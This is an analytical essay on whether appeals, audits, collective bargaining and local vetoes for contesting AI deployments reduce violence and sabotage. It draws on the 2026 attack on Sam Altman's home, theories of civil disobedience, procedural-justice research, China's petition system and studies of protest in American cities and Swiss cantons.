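# Formal routes for contesting AI deployment, and whether they prevent violence and sabotage

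## What it means to contest an AI deployment, and which resistance is illegitimate

To contest an AI deployment is to challenge a decision to put an AI system, or the infrastructure it runs on, into use in a particular place or for a particular purpose. The challenge may come from a person denied a benefit by an algorithm, a union whose members will work alongside the system, or people who live near a proposed data centre site. Contestability is the ability of such people to bring their challenge before someone who can change the decision. Some use formal routes, which are established procedures such as appeals, audits, collective bargaining and local votes. Others march or boycott. A very small number have turned to threats, sabotage or violence, and some researchers argue that more will do so where people see harm and find no lawful way to stop it, in which case a good appeals process would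 also help prevent attacks.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Recent versions of that argument rely on an attack in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), sworn by an FBI agent, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at about 3:37 a.m. at two neighbouring houses belonging to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The fire caught the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document. The first part listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and in it the writer presented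 himself as someone who advocates killing. The second discussed human extinction, and the third was a letter to Altman in case Altman survived.

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries up to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). US law counts firebombs as firearms. California prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to Newsday (2026), and he pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May.

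His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributes what happened to a mental health crisis and accused the authorities of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, or treatment in place of prosecution, though the defence was not pursuing it for the time being. Ward said he had been in acute psychosis. The judge set the preliminary hearing, where a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

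At that point, prosecutors had proved neither the act nor the intent to kill. Nor has anyone shown that Moreno-Gama looked for a lawful way to be heard and was denied one, which matters more for the argument about lawful routes than the verdict will. Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. Two years earlier, he had also been active on an online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Someone who tried persuasion, despaired of it and turned to violence could leave that record, but so could a forum member who fell ill.

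### The claim: harm without redress

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, gives the fullest statement of the claim. He argues that anger at a technology has tended to become violent when people believed both that the technology was doing them tangible harm and that no lawful channel would put the harm right. He gives more weight to the second belief, closure, and treats it as the most consistent precondition of violence in the theory he draws on. He finds grievances of this kind in three areas: the economy, where AI displaces workers and concentrates wealth; the state, which fails to govern AI or uses it for surveillance and killing; and personal life, where he cites suicides and psychotic episodes linked to chatbots.

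Two mechanisms are said to make AI worse than earlier technologies in this respect. The first is what Veilleux-Lepage calls the "accountability gap", the absence of any identifiable person who made the harmful decision. For example, an algorithm may refuse a benefits claim because of choices its designers made months earlier, knowing nothing about the claimant. He argues that people harmed in this way, with nobody to blame, turn on whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a councillor who voted for a data centre, or the data centre itself.

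This step is open to doubt. Veilleux-Lepage himself notes that research on political violence treats a nameable target as one of the things that turn discontent into action. If that is right, a harm that people cannot trace to anyone should lead to resignation at least as often as to attacks. His argument depends on people blaming a substitute, and he supports this with analogies, including Theodore Kaczynski's mail bombs against scientists and airline executives as representatives of an industrial order.

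The "tempo problem" is that regulators, labour law, schools and licensing bodies adapt over years or decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its launch in November 2022. In the meantime, people conclude that the formal channels for contesting AI are closed, and Veilleux-Lepage thinks they are often right.

He therefore argues that human oversight of consequential decisions, legally enforceable audits, clear lines of responsibility and accessible redress would all work as counterterrorism measures, because they would leave fewer people with only illegal outlets for their anger. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, uses his framework and reaches a similar conclusion, that governments should answer the public's concerns about AI and limit intelligence work to real signs of violent intent.

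Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges the main difficulty with his theory, which is that hundreds of millions of people live with the anxieties and frustrations he lists, yet he counts fewer than a handful of alleged attackers. He answers that grievance is necessary but never sufficient, and that other processes of radicalisation determine which few people act. He adds that he has not tested the theory against a representative set of cases and makes no predictions about when or how often violence will occur.

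The answer is fair, but it weakens the policy. A condition that holds for hundreds of millions of people is almost no help in identifying which of them are dangerous. Since perceived harm is enough on his account, a lawful route helps only if the potential attacker knows of it, trusts it and wants something it can grant. In 2020 arsonists destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in the United Kingdom after rumours that 5G signals spread Covid-19. It is hard to see what remedy an appeal panel could have offered them.

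### Four routes, and what people use them against

An appeal is a request that someone with authority reconsider a decision about a particular person. For example, a claimant whose payments stopped after a fraud-detection model flagged her asks a tribunal to restore them. An audit checks a system against some standard and is preferably done by people who did not build it, as when an outside tester sends matched applications through a hiring tool to see whether it marks women down. In workplace bargaining, employees negotiate collectively over how an employer will use a system. A nurses' union, for instance, might obtain a clause requiring a nurse to approve any shifts set by software. A local veto lets residents, or the council they elect, refuse a project, as when a town votes down the rezoning that a data centre needs.

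The routes differ in who has the right to bring a challenge (standing) and in what a successful challenge obtains (remedy). The claimant has standing in an appeal, and the union has it in bargaining. Audits are different because a regulator or the company itself usually commissions them, and the people the system sorts may never learn that one took place.

Much confusion about contestability comes from mixing up three things that people contest: a single output, such as a refusal or a score; the system that produced it; and the site where the hardware stands. A complaint about a site may have nothing to do with what the AI does. A neighbour who objects to a data centre's noise and water use would object just as much if the building served online shopping.

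Suppose an agency uses a model to decide 50,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 2,000 of them. If one in ten of those claimants appeals and every appeal succeeds, 200 people get their money and 1,800 do not. The model goes on making the same mistakes next year because the appeals corrected only individual outputs. Changing the system would take an audit, a negotiated limit or a decision to withdraw the model.

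Moreno-Gama's alleged grievance fits none of the three. The document police recovered concerned human extinction, which is an objection to building powerful AI at all. Veilleux-Lepage treats that kind of grievance as a separate pathway because the harm lies in the future. No tribunal, union or town council can grant what such an objector wants, so the case that publicized the claim is a poor test of whether these routes prevent similar cases.

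### Where the line falls

Lawful protest includes marches, petitions, boycotts, lawsuits and lawful strikes, as well as speech that its targets find offensive. Civil disobedience is openly breaking the law for a political purpose, as when residents sit down in front of a construction gate and wait for the police. Sabotage is deliberately damaging equipment or interfering with it so that it stops working. A threat is a statement to particular people that they will be harmed. Violence injures people or is meant to.

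Illegitimate resistance comprises violence, credible threats, intimidation and sabotage. Lawful protest is legitimate, however angry, and civil disobedience is a disputed borderline case. The test is conduct, whatever the merit of the cause. Anyone may accuse AI companies of gambling with everyone's life, but publishing executives' home addresses beside a call to kill them is illegitimate. The man who fired thirteen shots at an Indianapolis councillor's house in April 2026 and left a note against data centres acted illegitimately, even if every complaint about the project was sound.

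John Rawls gave the best-known account of the line between legitimate and illegitimate resistance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law with a political aim, whose participants accept the legal consequences to show their fidelity to law in general. He thought it justified in a nearly just society if it met three conditions. First, the injustice must be substantial and clear, by which he mainly meant violations of equal basic liberties and of fair equality of opportunity. Second, the protesters must already have appealed in good faith to the political majority and failed. Third, where several groups have equally good grounds for disobedience, they must show enough restraint that their combined lawbreaking does not undermine respect for the constitution.

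A blockade over electricity bills would have trouble meeting Rawls's demand for a clear injustice, but a sit-in at an agency whose model wrongly cuts off disabled claimants would meet it more easily. Rawls also requires a good-faith appeal, so protesters must first try a formal route if a working one exists. If none exists, or the one on offer cannot change anything, they can justify breaking the law sooner, provided they do so openly and harm nobody.

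Candice Delmas thinks this standard excludes too much. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she defends some resistance that is covert, evasive, offensive or destructive, including certain leaks and illegal help to migrants. Some of these acts, such as hiding a migrant, have to be done in secret. She also argues that people whom a legal system treats unjustly don't have to show fidelity to it by volunteering for prison. But she asks resisters to respect other people's basic interests, including their bodily safety. If an employee secretly copied an AI company's suppressed safety tests, the act would fail Rawls's definition but might well meet Delmas's conditions, whereas firebombing an occupied house would fail both.

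In practice, the two positions differ in who checks the resister's judgment. Under either, the person who breaks the law decides alone that lawful appeals are hopeless. Acting openly exposes that decision to neighbours, journalists and a court, a check that secrecy removes. Losing that check is serious with AI because well-known scientists and the heads of AI companies themselves warn of catastrophe. Veilleux-Lepage observes that someone can move from such warnings to violence by adding one premise, that the channels are closed, and that the attacker supplies this premise unaided.

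Treating all sabotage as illegitimate puts taping over a police camera in the same category as arson at a substation, and Delmas could reasonably object. Some acts can't be clearly classified as legitimate or illegitimate. In July 2018 Greenpeace France crashed a drone shaped like Superman into the spent-fuel building of the Bugey nuclear plant to expose its weak security, and a parliamentary inquiry flagged the failings within days. Greenpeace acted for a political end, and Rawls might have accepted the act, but a guard on duty that day would have had some difficulty telling it from an attack.

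### Who gains from the label

Calling resistance "illegitimate" is useful to whoever made the decision being contested. After the San Francisco attack, the city's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called for reflection on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified and asked people to cool both rhetoric and tactics. But he and other industry leaders have also spoken of mass unemployment and mass destruction, so it is unclear whose rhetoric should cool. If only critics are expected to tone down their rhetoric, companies get quieter opposition without having to answer it, and police get a reason to watch peaceful opponents. Abrams notes that law enforcement has begun to monitor local resistance to data centres as a possible security threat.

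The U.S. Attorney for the district, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an aim to change public policy or coerce officials. The political motive that Rawls requires of civil disobedience here makes the offence more serious and gives prosecutors stronger legal tools. Ward suggested that prosecutors were trying to win favour with Altman.

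Critics of AI have their own interest in a sharp line between legitimate opposition and violence, and PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, both condemned the attack. Advocates of regulation can benefit from blurring that line, because "Regulate, or there will be more of this" is a powerful argument for measures they already wanted. The claim that closing formal routes leads to violence can be used in the same way. Veilleux-Lepage and Abrams both warn against treating opposition as extremism, but many people support their conclusion, stronger governance of AI, for other reasons.

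### Three reasons for contestability

Those other reasons should be considered separately because each has its own test. The simplest is that contestability corrects errors. Automated decisions are sometimes wrong, the people they affect often know facts the system lacks, and a challenge brings those facts to someone who can act on them. A route passes this test if it finds and reverses wrong decisions at a tolerable cost, whether or not anyone was angry about them.

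A person whose liberty, income or home is at stake has a right to reasons and a hearing even if the decision is correct, so an agency with a flawless model would still have to explain its decisions to claimants. Residents have a comparable claim to a say in what a company builds beside them, though how far that claim extends, and whether it amounts to a veto, is a political question.

Keeping the peace is the disputed reason. It rests on the prediction that people who can challenge a decision will be less inclined to threaten others or destroy property. Research on procedural justice, the tendency to accept decisions more readily when the process seems fair, gives this prediction some initial plausibility. But a process can serve one of the three reasons without serving the others. An audit may remove thousands of errors without calming anyone, because nobody outside the agency hears of it,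 and a generous settlement may calm a neighbourhood without correcting any errors. People may also have a right to a hearing even if it leaves them angrier than before.

Designers who justify these routes only as a way to prevent violence and sabotage will also tend to build them where threats are loudest, leaving nothing for people who suffer wrong decisions in silence. They will struggle to show that the routes work, too. If attacks average four a year, chance alone will produce a year with two or fewer about one time in four, so a fall by half in the year after a reform would be weak evidence that the reform worked. Corrected errors and completed hearings are far easier to count, and they would justify a good route even if it never prevented an attack.

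## Why a formal route might calm a conflict or inflame it

A resident who speaks against a data centre at a planning hearing and loses may accept the result or leave angrier. Social scientists have explained both reactions, but mostly by studying customers, litigants, employees and protesters, and rarely people who object to AI. The same hearing can calm some people and anger others, so those designing such a process need to know which effect is likely to be larger, and when.

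### Voice, exit and the fair hearing

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two things people can do when an organisation they depend on lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaining, which he called voice. When exit is easy, dissatisfied people leave and there is little conflict, but when it is hard, voice is all they have. A benefits claimant can't take her claim to a rival agency, and a family beside a data centre can leave only by selling a house that the data centre may have made harder to sell. A rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere, but that may not help if other employers use the same screening tool.

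Hirschman's concept of voice covers everything from "faint grumbling to violent protest", so a formal route makes one kind of voice easier to use than the others. The simplest way it could calm a conflict is by replacing more dangerous kinds. Someone who can file a form that an official must answer has less reason to seek attention in a more dangerous way, provided that the form has some chance of working.

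Substitution does nothing for people who use the route and lose. The research relevant to them is on procedural justice, which the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began in the 1970s with simulated legal disputes. They separated control over the decision from control over the process, meaning control over the evidence and arguments that the decision maker hears. *Voice Content* (Menke 1990) reviews their experiments. When the outcome was the same, participants rated it fairer after an adversarial procedure, where each side presents its own case, than after an inquisitorial one, where the decision maker investigates. Participants also ranked five procedures and put bargaining without a third party last, although it left the disputants in full control of the decision. A bargain in that experiment could only give one side everything, which probably lowered bargaining's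 ranking. People seemed willing to let somebody else decide as long as they controlled what that person heard. A later study found much the same preference in several countries, whatever kind of court each country used.

By 1988, when the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler reviewed this work, researchers had linked fair procedures to greater satisfaction with decisions, better opinions of the authorities and more compliance with laws and judgments. Lind and Tyler described a "cushion of support" that protects an institution when it has to deliver bad news. Consistent with this, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, found that the fairness of a procedure matters most to people whose outcome is unfavourable. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students thought a procedure was, but actually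 speaking did not. If that holds outside the laboratory, an appeals process could reassure some of the many claimants who never appeal.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of questionnaire ratings, often by students with little at stake, and a person can rate a process as unfair without resorting to violence or sabotage. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) instead measured theft in manufacturing plants during a temporary 15% pay cut. Theft rose where managers cut pay, but it rose less where they explained the reasons thoroughly and sensitively. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring sabotage, though the parallel is loose. The employees received an explanation but had no chance to contest the cut, and theft, unlike sabotage, recovers some of the money the thief thinks the firm owes him.

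Researchers disagree about why people value a hearing, and the answer matters to anyone designing one. One explanation is self-interest: a hearing improves people's chance of getting what they want, so they should not value one that can't change anything. The other is that being heard tells people the authority regards them as full members of the group, which they value even when they lose. Both seem to be partly true. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who could speak only after the decision was final thought the procedure fairer than students who could not speak at all, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand. Menke ran a simulated performance appraisal with 104 undergraduates and found that both influence over the result and respectful treatment made the procedure seem fairer. It would be risky for an official to conclude from these laboratory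 tasks that a hearing with no power to change the decision is acceptable when a family's income or home is at stake.

### Lawyers, lobbyists and isolated militants

Formal routes also change the organisations that objectors form. Suppose a state regulator agrees to hear objections to a data centre's power contract. To take part, a residents' group needs documents, an expert on electricity rates and someone who understands filing deadlines, so it hires a lawyer. It has to raise money to pay the lawyer, and donors usually prefer a court case to a blockade. Within a year or so, the people who can talk to regulators are running the group, and its members spend their time on affidavits. Sociologists call this channelling. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) studied foundations' grants to the American civil rights movement and found that the money mostly followed protest and went to professional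 organisations.

Channelling a dispute into a formal route limits objectors to arguments the rules allow, so a group that opposes a data centre because its members distrust AI may find itself arguing about transformer noise. Members who joined because of that distrust may then leave, including some of the angriest.

A pending case also gives moderates something to lose. If a militant sets fire to a substation a week before the ruling, the company will use the fire against everyone who opposes the project. Moderates therefore have reason to condemn the militants, shut them out of meetings and perhaps call the police. This makes it harder for militants who need money, recruits or their neighbours' silence to get them. Moderates with no prospect of success gain less by opposing militants, though many do so anyway on principle, as PauseAI did after the attack on Altman's home.

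Isolating militants can backfire, because moderates are the people most likely to talk them out of violence. Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow argued that political violence in Italy grew in the early 1970s partly because mass protest declined and small groups competed for the remaining activists.

### When a hearing makes things worse

People can be angrier after being heard and ignored than after not being heard at all. The psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues called this the frustration effect. One explanation is that a claimant who has never been heard can blame a bad decision on the agency's ignorance, but if the agency repeats its decision after she has explained her situation, she is likely to conclude that it doesn't care. In experiments that Folger's group published in 1979, the effect appeared when people who had given their views learned that a peer also considered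 the outcome unfair. A public meeting creates that condition because objectors hear one another's complaints.

Timing and equal treatment matter too. In the two experiments of *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?*, participants who could speak only after the decision reacted worse than those who spoke before it, but only when the leader seemed confident. Their negative emotions made them more willing to withdraw, which is again a form of exit. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues, in *How do people react to negative procedures?*, found the worst reactions among people who were refused a say that someone else received, in a setting that made them suspect bias. A council comes close to combining these conditions if it signs the contract first, then hears the developer at length and gives residents two minutes each.

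Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies research on procedural justice to AI and argues that people accept algorithmic power more readily when they have a "credible second look", meaning an accessible challenge, impartial review and effective redress. He thinks published rules and orderly procedures can raise legitimacy by themselves, and cites survey evidence that they did so in China even for online censorship, though less than signs of fair treatment did. But he argues that the same formalities lower legitimacy once the public thinks they are for show. He supports this last point with theory and earlier writing on organisations, and does not test it on people affected by an AI system.

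A hearing can also inflame a conflict by helping opponents find one another. Before the council announces it, people who dislike a project may each think they are alone. The notice gives them a date, a place and a document to object to, and they can use the list of speakers to organise. This may partly explain why Peter Eisinger found the most protest in American cities that were neither fully open nor fully closed to outsiders. More protest is compatible with less sabotage, though, and a hearing that only draws a crowd has done no harm. Mobilisation is a danger when the newly organised opponents lose, because they then have both a grievance and the means to act together.

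### Rewarded disruption in China

China's petition system shows what can happen when officials respond mainly to trouble. Citizens have a constitutional right to petition, and they may take complaints about local officials to "letters and visits" offices at every level from the county to the capital. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) uses interviews and archives to describe the prescribed procedure. The petitioner waits several days for a registration form, has a short interview and receives a referral, usually back to a local government office. Local officials sometimes dismissed these referrals as "waste paper, less useful than toilet paper". Petition offices often passed the referrals to the officials the petitioner was complaining about, who then retaliated.

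The courts were a weak alternative. According to a 2005 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, courts accepted about 90,000 lawsuits a year against local authorities, and the government lost fewer than one in four.

Petitioners learned that other methods worked better. Xi Chen, a political scientist, studied 644 cases and found that taking a petition to a higher level of government made a procedurally effective response 13.8 times as likely. He reports in *"Troublemaking" Tactics and Their Efficacy* (2011) that petitioners generally regard "troublemaking" as indispensable. In one of his examples, the families of twelve children in Yancheng objected to a change in school admissions, and in September 2010 the children held their first class of the year in the rain outside the city government's compound.

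Officials then made disruption more valuable by trying to suppress it. From late 2004 the central government ranked provinces by how many of their people police had caught petitioning in "non-normal" ways in Beijing, such as rushing the gates of government buildings. A poor ranking could hurt a provincial leader's chances of promotion, so provinces ranked prefectures, and the pressure reached the counties. Li and colleagues found county officials threatening petitioners, paying them to stop and bribing staff in the capital to delete registrations. One former soldier, who had injured his legs falling off a roof while spying on women in a shower room, claimed he had been on duty and threatened to leave for Beijing whenever he needed money. Carl Minzner, a legal scholar, argued in *Riots and Cover-Ups* (2009) that punishing officials for the number of petitions encourages them to suppress complaints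 and encourages citizens to organise larger and more disruptive ones. Gui, Yin and Nie report in *Interest articulation, social stability and public governance* that professional petitioners appeared and that farmers' trust in the government fell after they petitioned.

The history also supports the other inflaming mechanisms. When Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao took power in 2002 and 2003 and presented themselves as friends of ordinary people, petitioners poured into Beijing. Registered petitions rose by nearly 60% in the summer of 2003 and by another 58% in 2004, although injustice had not noticeably deepened. In 2003 the new leaders also abolished the detention system that police had used to send migrants home, which made it safer to stay in the capital. Petitioners gathered near one railway station and preferred to come during the March session of the national legislature and on National Legal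 Education Day.

The clearest case of frustration inflaming a conflict comes from Hanyuan county, Sichuan, where a dam was displacing residents. In September 2004 four men spent nearly two weeks in Beijing pressing for compensation. They visited 23 ministries and got one formal answer, which was that the matter was outside that ministry's jurisdiction. They then went home and launched a protest that turned violent and shook the province for weeks. But Li and colleagues also report that many disappointed petitioners gave up, and the four men might have organised the protest even if no ministry had received them.

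China is an imperfect guide to AI disputes elsewhere. Most "non-normal" petitioning was not violent, and much of it would count as lawful protest or civil disobedience under the definitions used here. The Yancheng families, for example, broke nothing. Chen's findings are therefore stronger evidence that officials rewarded embarrassment than that they rewarded sabotage. China's petitioners also had no competitive elections or independent courts to turn to. Still, an American county that ignored forty letters about a data centre and opened negotiations the morning after someone cut a cable would create the same incentive.

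Repression eventually reduced the number of petitioners in China. Police hired informants and watched activists around the clock, and the wave of petitioning was largely over by 2008. Chen argues in *China at the Tipping Point?* (2013) that such methods sometimes work in the short term but are unsustainable, and that China's leaders showed little respect for formal procedures.

### A simple choice model

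One calculation can cover substitution, closure and rewarded disruption. Suppose an objector is deciding between a formal route and some unlawful disruption, such as blocking a site or damaging equipment. For each option, she multiplies her chance of winning by the stake, which is how much she would gain if the authority reversed its decision. She then subtracts the downsides, which include time, fees, the risk of prison and the discomfort of doing something she thinks wrong. The stake here is 100, in arbitrary units, and all the numbers below are invented.

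| Situation | Formal route | Unlawful disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Working route | 0.20 × 100 − 5 = 15 | 0.30 × 100 − 25 = 5 |
| Route's chance cut to 5% | 0.05 × 100 − 5 = 0 | 0.30 × 100 − 25 = 5 |
| Working route, but authorities concede to disruption half the time | 0.20 × 100 − 5 = 15 | 0.50 × 100 − 25 = 25 |

In the first row she chooses the route even though disruption is more likely to succeed, because disruption costs 20 more, a fifth of the stake. The route remains the better choice as long as its chance of success is less than 20 percentage points below that of disruption. If disruption succeeds 30% of the time, the route needs a chance above 10%. If the authorities start giving in to disruption half the time, the route needs a chance above 30%, three times as high.

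A route's chance of success should be measured across everyone with a grievance, including people the route turns away. The Chinese government's record of losing fewer than one lawsuit in four leaves out everyone whose case the courts refused to accept, so its apparent closeness to the working route in the table is misleading.

She can also stay at home, which is worth 0. If the police raise the penalty for disruption to 50, disruption is worth −20 to her, and if the route has a 5% chance of success, it is worth no more than staying at home. So she does nothing, like the petitioners who gave up. In this model, closing the route leads to disruption only when disruption is worth more to her than staying at home. An authority that has closed its routes and sees no trouble therefore can't conclude that people are content.

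The arithmetic also shows a weakness in the claim that a good route prevents disruption. With the numbers in the first row, four objectors in five lose, and disruption is still worth 5 to each of them. An objector therefore does best by using the route first and turning to disruption after losing, which is worth 15 + 0.80 × 5 = 19. A good route satisfies those who win, but it only delays disruption by the rest unless losing makes disruption worth less to them.

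Procedural justice and frustration can be understood as claims about how a hearing changes the objector's stake. If a fair hearing leaves her less aggrieved after losing and her stake falls below about 83, disruption is no longer worthwhile and she stops. If the hearing insults her and her stake rises to 120, disruption is worth 11, more than twice its value before the hearing. A fair hearing could also stiffen the authority's resolve and reduce public sympathy for the objector. If her chance of winning by disruption then falls below 25%, disruption isn't worth attempting at her original stake.

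### Where the model fails

In the model, an objector wants a concession, but a lone attacker may not. Someone who wants revenge or fame gets it from the act itself, whatever the authority does next. A lone attacker also has no organisation that might take on lawyers once it gained access, and no moderate allies to desert him. The model has a problem with groups too. If a town defeats a data centre, every resident benefits, including those who did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the risk to others. The people who take the risk anyway are few and unusual, and the average resident's gains and losses are a poor guide to theirs.

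The model also assumes that people can judge their chances fairly accurately, which illness prevents some from doing. One petitioner from Heilongjiang insisted that a Beijing official had taken her husband's job and escaped punishment because he was Deng Xiaoping's illegitimate son. Li and colleagues think that some petitioners had psychological problems before they began and that others developed them during the agonising process of petitioning. A badly run route could therefore harm the people least able to cope with it, and even a good one will leave some of them unsatisfied. Other demands are rational but impossible to grant. A petitioner from Henan would stop only when local officials could no longer harm innocent people like him.

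People who believe that human extinction is at stake present a different difficulty. If the stake in the working-route example rises from 100 to 1,000, the route is worth 195 and disruption 275. The consequences that deterred the objector from disruption haven't changed, but they are now trivial beside the stake. With these numbers, disruption is worth more than the route at any stake above 200. If the stake includes the whole future of humanity, even a prison sentence can become negligible in the calculation.

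The remaining variable is the chance that disruption will work. If firebombing an executive's house does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, its expected benefit is zero however large the stake, and if the attack discredits everyone who shares the attacker's fears, the expected benefit is negative. Many people who fear extinction from AI also refuse on principle to hurt anyone, whatever the stakes, and the model doesn't account for that refusal.

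### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Researchers should judge whether a formal route calms or inflames a conflict by comparing unlawful acts rather than counting protests, because a hearing can raise attendance at lawful protests and lower the number of threats in the same month. The comparisons should include people who lost their challenges.

If procedural justice outweighs frustration, people who were heard and lost should make fewer threats than similar people who never had a hearing. If frustration is stronger, they should make more, especially where the hearing came after the decision or where hardly anyone wins. The self-interest account implies that the benefit of a hearing falls towards zero as the success rate falls. If people value being heard for its own sake, some benefit should remain even when the success rate is very low. A researcher could test this by comparing appeal panels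 that reverse one decision in five with panels that reverse one in a hundred.

If a formal route calms a conflict through channelling and isolation, opposition groups should spend more on lawyers and experts after it opens, and their leaders should denounce sabotage sooner and cooperate more with the police. Unlawful acts should become rarer, and those that remain should come from smaller groups. If the route mobilises people, new groups and larger crowds should appear around hearing dates, and the period after an adverse ruling should be the most dangerous. Closing the route should then lead to more unlawful acts if it had been calming the conflict, and fewer if it had mainly mobilised people.

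If people turn to disruption because it is rewarded, threats and sabotage should increase after an authority gives in to them. They should also spread to other places where the same authority decides, even if the formal route there is good and unchanged. A concession won through the formal route should not have this effect, and might draw more people into using it.

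## What research on protest and political violence shows

Political scientists have compared cities, countries and Swiss cantons to see whether people protest, riot or attack others less often when they have lawful ways to influence a decision. Most counted demonstrations, because newspapers report them and survey respondents admit to attending them. Fewer studied riots, and fewer still studied deaths. The evidence covers three outcomes: lawful protest; disorder, meaning riots, mass clashes with police and the destruction of property; and attacks on people, from an assault on a neighbour to an assassination or a civil war.

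### Lawful protest in American cities

Much of this research uses the idea of a political opportunity structure, meaning whatever in a city's politics helps or hinders people who want something from the government. Eisinger developed it in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1972) to explain why some cities had more protest than others. Residents can put more pressure on an elected mayor, who needs their votes, than on a professional manager, who answers to the council that hired him. A minority concentrated in one neighbourhood has a better chance of winning a seat if each ward elects its own council member than if the whole city votes on every seat.

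Eisinger, a political scientist, tested two predictions. The first was that protest rises steadily as a city's government becomes more closed to residents' influence, because people who lack formal ways to influence it protest instead. The second was that protest peaks in partly open cities, where people can see that pressure might work and lose patience with how slowly things change. On this view, protest is dangerous and futile in a completely closed city and unnecessary in a completely open one.

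He drew a random sample of 56 cities with populations between 100,000 and a million and kept the 43 whose newspapers he could get on microfilm. His assistants read each paper from May through October 1968 and recorded the marches, sit-ins, pickets and rallies aimed at local government. They left out riots, shootings, and campus and anti-war protests. Of the 120 protests they recorded, all but seven were peaceful. Officials met or spoke to the protesters in 58% of cases and conceded something in 15%.

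By some measures, protest was more common where government looked accessible. Eleven of the 17 cities with mayors had three or more protests, compared with eight of the 26 with city managers. Black residents protested more where their share of council seats came closer to their share of the population. But protest was also more common in cities with high crime and cities where few people had managerial jobs, which Eisinger took as signs of a closed system. When he ranked forms of government from most open to most closed, the cities with the most protests fell between the extremes. They had mayors but elected every council member citywide.

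The evidence for this curve is thin. Having a mayor accounted for about 12% of the variation in protest between cities, while population alone accounted for about 21%. Most of the forms of government Eisinger ranked included only a few cities, so two or three unusual cities could change the curve's shape. His theory is about what happens in one city as its political system opens up, but he compared different cities in a single summer. Eisinger concluded that political structure "plays only one small part".

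Eisinger did not think the curve applied to violence. In his view, protesters weigh the costs of what they do and rely on an unspoken threat of disorder, whereas violent actors "have essentially thrown cost considerations to the winds". He thought local politics could explain protest but not riots, which had broken out even in supposed model cities such as New Haven and Detroit. However, *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004), a review of the field, describes his study as an explanation of riots and says that open cities prevented them by inviting conventional participation. Citing the curve to show that partial access causes violence therefore relies on a claim that Eisinger rejected.

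### Ballot rights in Switzerland

Switzerland allows a cleaner comparison because its 26 cantons belong to one national political system but differ in how easily citizens can force a popular vote on a law or a spending decision. Fatke and Freitag (2012), in *Direct Democracy*, used an index that scores each canton from 1 to 6 on its signature requirements, deadlines and spending thresholds. They combined it with a 2003 survey in which 5,891 people said whether they had attended a demonstration in the previous five years. About 16% had. The figure was 24% in Geneva, which has the weakest rights, and 3% in Glarus, which has the strongest, although the survey included only 32 people from Glarus.

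After adjusting for age, education, political views, union membership, language, urbanisation and several other factors, they estimated that an average person's chance of having demonstrated was 18.5% in the canton with the weakest ballot rights and 6.5% in the one with the strongest. The difference was almost the same between the cantons that held the fewest popular votes (18.1%) and those that held the most (6.6%). Both results held when they left out any one canton. They concluded that ballot rights reduce protest because people who can overturn a law by voting have less reason to march against it.

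This doesn't contradict Eisinger's curve, since no Swiss canton is closed enough to fall on its rising side. Fatke and Freitag call their results "suggestive and explorative", with good reason. A single survey can't show what happens when a canton grants or removes a right. French- and Italian-speaking cantons have weaker rights and a different idea of democracy, and 26 cantons are too few to separate the effects of the two with much confidence. Fatke and Freitag also warn that new ballot rights could at first increase protest in a country without Switzerland's political habits.

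For anyone worried about sabotage, the larger problem is the outcome, since a referendum that replaces a march has made nobody safer.

Researchers have also asked whether these rights make people trust the authorities more, which might affect how people respond to losing. Paul Bauer and Matthias Fatke reported in 2014 that trust in cantonal authorities was higher where citizens had extensive rights but lower where they often used them. One explanation is that voters take each referendum as a sign that their representatives needed correcting. Another is that people who already distrust their government call more referendums. Bauer and Fatke tried to rule out the second explanation by using population density to predict how often a canton voted, but density could affect trust in other ways.

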